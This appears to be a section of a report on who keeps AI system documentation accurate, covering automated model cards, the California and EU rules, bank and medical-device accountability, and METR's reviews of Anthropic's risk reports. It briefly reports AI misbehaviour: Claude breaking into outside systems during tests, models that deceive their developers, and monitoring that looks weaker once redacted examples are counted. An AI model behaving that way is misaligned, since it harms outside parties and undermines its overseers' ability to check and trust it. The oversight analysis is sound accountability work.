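Organizations could avoid some of this work by letting software fill in part of the record. A release pipeline, the series of automated steps that builds, tests and installs a new version of a system, already contains the version number, date and test scores. A program can copy these into the record at every release. If the supplier's pipeline had been connected to the council's record, the entry would have changed from version 3 to version 4 on the day of the swap.

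A program can copy a test score, but a person has to decide whether the test still measures anything useful. A person published OpenAI's wrong medical score for GPT-6 Astra, and an automatic system would have published it too. Describing the system's intended use, its known failures and the people it affects also takes judgment, partly because the facts often lie outside the pipeline. For example, the supplier's software has no field for recording that a tenant missed a deadline.

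In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) of the software company Red Hat propose a system card that other programs can read. Each known safety flaw would have an identifier, much as publicly known security vulnerabilities already do, and the card would show which flaws the developer had fixed. If the supplier recorded that version 4 gives wrong eviction deadlines, every council using that version could receive an automatic warning. Someone would still have to find the flaw and be willing to report it.

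A language model can also write the descriptive parts of a card, with mixed results. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two such tools on the same 48 Hugging Face models. The first tool rearranged existing cards to fit a standard template, with strict instructions not to add anything. It kept a median of 93.8% of the original information, but less than half in the worst case. It also invented or misread something in about 10% of sections and subsections, and these errors were much more common in some places than in others.

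| Part of the card | Share of the 48 rearranged cards with invented or misread text |
|---|---|
| Intended users | 31% |
| Ethical considerations | 31% |
| Reasons for choosing the training data | 17% |
| Date | 10% |
| Version | 8% |
| How to cite the model | 0% |

In almost every case in the section on intended users, the tool had expanded or generalized the list of users, for instance by adding businesses and educators. In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section. In one card, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original. A hurried approver might well miss these additions, because they look like the vague sentences people write themselves.

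The second tool wrote new cards from the files and research papers that accompanied each model, without seeing the existing card. Toma and colleagues found that 54% of these cards were entirely correct, and that the others had a median of one wrong section or subsection. The tool can get nearly every section right and still produce many cards that need correcting, because the template has about 30 sections and subsections. If errors were independent and equally likely in each, an error rate of 2% per part would leave about 45% of cards with at least one mistake (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45).

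The test probably overstates how well the tools work on less popular models. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and the research papers were the most useful source. A tool would have much less source material for an obscure model with no paper. The tools also ran on Google models that are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect tool could not report later failures if nobody had updated its source files since launch. A tool that relies mainly on a launch paper may produce a fluent new card that is already out of date.

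### Who answers for a generated card?

A language model cannot be an accountable owner in Bovens's sense, since it faces no consequences for a false sentence. The person who approves the card for publication should answer for its errors, just as she would if a junior colleague had written it. If a faulty template puts the same error into 500 cards, whoever runs the tool should also have to explain the error.

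Toma and colleagues suggest that people focus their checks on the sections where errors are most common. This is practical, but those sections are also hard to check. A reviewer has to know the model's users to notice that "educators" does not belong on the list, whereas anyone can compare a version number with the pipeline. The second tool had to cite a source for every piece of information, which helps, but many of its errors were citations that did not support the text, so the reviewer still has to read the source.

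Labeling the sentences a program wrote and recording who checked them would also help. Otherwise, when somebody complains, the organization may find that the supposed author only ran the program.

### The council's chatbot under each arrangement

In September, the supplier replaced version 3 with version 4, which made the council's sentence about eviction deadlines false. The table applies each arrangement to that change.

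| Arrangement | What probably happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Housing team maintains the entry | An officer notices odd answers in tenants' complaints and corrects the entry | Nobody connects the complaints with a new model |
| Central digital office maintains it | The office asks every team at its next review whether anything has changed | The housing team says no, because it has not heard of the swap |
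| Head of housing answers for it | She orders a test once she hears of the problem | She hears of it from a reporter |
| Release gate | The council tests version 4 first and either refuses it or rewrites the entry | The supplier replaces the model without asking |
| Separate reviewer | The reviewer repeats the 200 test questions and finds the wrong dates | The next check is months away, or covers other systems |

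Only the gate is designed to catch the error before a tenant sees it. It is also the hardest for the council to set up, because the supplier controls the release. The council would need a contract that requires notice of a new model and lets the council keep the old one during testing. A small council may lack the bargaining power to get this, and a supplier with hundreds of customers may be unable to run a different version for each.

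If the council cannot get a gate, the monthly retest suggested earlier is probably the best substitute. The housing officer who runs it should add questions from recent complaints, since the original 200 will not cover every new fault.

### Which combinations have the best support?

In the best-supported arrangement, the team that runs the system maintains its record, every significant change triggers an update, and someone outside the team tests a sample of systems. The team knows the system, the trigger makes clear when an update is due, and the outside tester can find errors that the team missed or preferred not to mention. Support for this arrangement is still modest and rests on the software analogies, the calculations of delays, and cases in which people who had only read the documents missed a fault that testing could have revealed.

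Once an organization has more than a handful of systems, it helps to have a central office that mainly maintains the list of systems, keeps old versions of their records and returns stock answers to be rewritten. The office should usually leave the description of a system to people who have used it. A senior official who is accountable for the records needs the power to delay a release and enough staff time to assign to the work. Without these, she can be blamed for inaccurate records but can do little to prevent them.

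The weakest arrangement is probably a central office that writes the entries and a senior official who signs them, because neither has to open the chatbot. A council with one housing chatbot would probably do better with an officer who has an afternoon a month to test it and a colleague from another department who occasionally repeats her tests.

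## Do legal duties and outside checks make records more accurate?

A council or company can abandon its own arrangements when they become a nuisance, but the law still binds it, and it has less control over what an outsider finds. A law that requires a company to publish a record does not make the record accurate, however. Someone with enough access has to test it, and most readers can only compare one version with the next.

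### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, covers companies that train "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of such models.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must give the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

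This works like a release gate, except that the company cannot waive it. But the law does not define "substantially modified", so the company makes the first judgment about whether an update qualifies. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have small effects, and a company that sincerely believes this about an update will not write a new report. The law also does not require a company to revise an old report when it discovers a fault in an unchanged model, so Anthropic could leave the Haiku 4.5 card as it was after finding the false murder tip.

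According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, large companies must also "publish and keep current" a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and publish any important change, with their reasons for it, within 30 days.

A company has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developer in dangerous ways. The false tip injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted. Even if it had, Anthropic took nine days to tell the police, which is within the 15-day limit. The public cannot request these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

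SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large company, but nothing from the employee who wrote or approved the statement. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. The ban would not cover OpenAI's wrong medical score for GPT-6 Astra, because the score had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

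No penalty under the law appears to have become public in its first eleven months. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more than its fines, because outsiders can rarely tell when a statement about an unreleased test is false.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must include the system's version and the changes the provider has made to the system. This duty is stronger than California's because it continues after release.

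The EU's duty to keep files on high-risk AI up to date doesn't bind anyone yet, so no regulator can have fined a provider for breaching it. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review, gives both dates.

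The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A provider must keep documentation of how it trained and tested its model and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also keep companies that build products on the model informed about what it can and cannot do. It would have to inform a supplier that built a grant chatbot on its model, but not the department that bought the chatbot, which would depend on the supplier to pass the information on.

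A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to revise a model's documentation when the model changes and to keep the old versions for ten years. Those old versions would let the AI Office detect the kind of overwriting found in the US inventories.

For the most powerful models, signatories also send the AI Office a report on why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. If a planned change to the model would undermine the argument, they must finish updating the report before they release the change. This is a better trigger than "substantially modified", because a small edit can matter more than a large one. However, the public sees at most a summary, so it has to trust the AI Office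 to notice when the argument no longer holds.

The Act binds companies, not individuals. Signatories to the code are expected to assign responsibility for risks to particular managers, but the code doesn't make those managers liable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. It does not appear to have announced any such fine.

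### Medical devices and the person responsible

Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required each manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person must make sure the company keeps its technical documentation up to date, checks its devices before release, monitors them after sale and reports serious incidents. The role requires a relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience without one. The manufacturer gives the person's name to the authorities, so an inspector who finds an outdated document knows whom to ask.

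Under similar rules for chatbots, the supplier's responsible person would have broken her duty if the file still described version 3 after the September swap. She would therefore have a strong reason to make the engineers tell her about a new version in advance. The regulation also forbids the manufacturer from disadvantaging her for doing her job properly, but it doesn't protect her from a regulator looking for someone to blame. Whether she can be fined depends on the country.

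Nobody appears to have compared manufacturers' documents before and after this rule. Even if the documents did improve, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to the responsible person, because the same regulation also made outside inspections much stricter.

The scandal that helped bring about the regulation suggests that inspection may matter more. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its paperwork described an approved gel. A responsible person who only read the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. The inspectors announced their visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. A court sentenced the founder to four years in prison in 2013, and inspectors must now also make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

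### Banks and the senior manager

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will default. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises British banks, some of which use their own approved models to calculate their capital. Since May 2024, it has expected those banks to make a senior manager responsible for how they manage the risk of their models being wrong. It also expects them to keep a complete inventory of their models and to have each model tested by people who did not build it. These expectations combine a central list, a senior official and a separate reviewer, three of the arrangements that an organization might otherwise choose among.

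Naming the manager matters because of wider rules for senior bankers, in force since 2016. The regulator approves her appointment, and the bank files a statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her personally, provided it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the rules took effect.

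The regulator has used this power, though not over a model's documentation. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from the supplier that it was ready. The bank had already been fined £48.65 million. Nobody can fine a head of housing who makes a similar mistake by accepting a supplier's word that nothing has changed.

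Most firms the authority surveyed for its own 2020 evaluation of the regime reported better behavior. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and better behavior doesn't necessarily make an inventory more accurate. There seems to be no published before-and-after comparison of banks' model records.

Personal liability could also make records worse. A manager who might be fined for a false sentence has a strong incentive to choose one too vague to be false, such as "may occasionally provide incomplete information". She may also spend her time documenting that she asked the right questions, which protects her even if the answers were wrong. And a company might give the role to someone without the authority to delay a release, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

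The banking rules deal with scapegoating better than the device rules, because the manager has to be senior and the regulator can fine the bank as well. Neither does much to prevent vague wording. To prevent it, a regulator would have to ask for specific facts, such as an error rate and the date of the last test, and treat a general assurance as a missing answer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers an update | Known penalties |
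|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Release of a new or substantially modified model; yearly review of the framework | None apparent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Any change that makes the documentation out of date | None possible before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | The provider | A change to the model, or a reason to doubt the argument about its risks | None apparent |
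| EU medical device rules | The manufacturer, with duties for a named person | Any change that makes the documentation out of date | Unclear, as each country sets its own |
| UK bank rules | The bank and a senior manager | A change to a model, and regular retesting | At least one manager, over a computer migration |

### What METR found in Anthropic's earlier reports

When a law only requires a company to write a record, an outside evaluator can test whether the record is accurate. Anthropic has let METR examine several of its risk reports, which makes it an unusually good example of what such a check can achieve.

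In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had cut from the public version of a report and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. For a review of another report in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the clearest example of a correct conclusion based on a poor record. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly based on a staff survey. METR's review (2026) found that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

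METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second version of its review to account for the changes. METR kept one criticism in that version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It said Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI took over research entirely, but not what would happen if AI only made research much faster, which had become the main question by August.

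### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. It therefore matters whether the company estimates the speedup at just above or just below a factor of two.

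In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

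METR was right about this, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic's sentence was specific and matched the company's best estimate, but a reader would reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

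METR could say this because it had also done a much larger investigation, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

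The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and got 1.4 when it included other developers' models in its analysis of test scores. It also relied on Anthropic's data and interviews and, as Brinsa notes, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR was therefore less able to check the company's figures than to check whether they supported the company's argument.

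Anthropic changed its public position soon afterward. In the week METR published, the company wrote in its S-1 (the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, later wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions.

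An S-1 differs from a risk report in who is accountable for it. If an S-1 contains a materially false statement, US securities law lets investors sue the company, its directors and the officers who signed the filing. The risk of being sued may have encouraged caution. But METR's findings appeared between the two filings, and Anthropic's own data may also have changed, so we can't tell from the timing what caused the amendment.

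### The misalignment section

METR had much less access when it reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small edits in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

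They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

They also reported that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Finding this kind of omission requires reading both versions, and a legal ban on false statements may not cover it.

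### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its investigation of AI research, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

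This is much better than a vague summary, but Anthropic alone decided what to cut. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also thought Congress should subpoena the full version.

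A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), writing the same day under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

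Byrne's second request is hard to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because rivals would learn nothing from a document that the committee kept secret, though it could leak. The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, but it probably has little practical power to make a Californian company hand over documents.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

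He wrote this in September, before METR published its harshest findings. Those findings show that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic despite the social ties. They don't rebut his point about authority, which the abandoned check on computing power supports. METR itself has noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, a concern that a bank examiner does not have.

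More authority would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor can recount survey answers or compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with the company's own estimates, but a claim that the risk is "low" is much harder to audit.

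An audit of a report also may not identify who is accountable for it. In their letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked who, "if anyone", had been responsible for reviewing network logs from the tests in which Claude broke into outside systems. They had already asked this in August, but the company's first response did not address it. They would not have had to repeat the question if a law had required a named person, as the device and banking rules do.

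### What readers can find by themselves

People without special access can still compare Anthropic's two risk reports from 2026. A security blogger did so in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), posted the day after the second report appeared, and found that the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also retroactively worsened its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. Readers could not have known that the February assessment was too favorable until Anthropic told them.

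Reports are harder to compare when the company changes its definitions as well as its ratings. The introduction to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A reader who sees the same rating in both reports has to check whether it still means the same thing. Anthropic makes this easier by listing the changes in the introduction, since the report is 186 pages long.

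In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by those 186 pages because the company had volunteered several embarrassing facts. But his reassurance depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which no reader can check.
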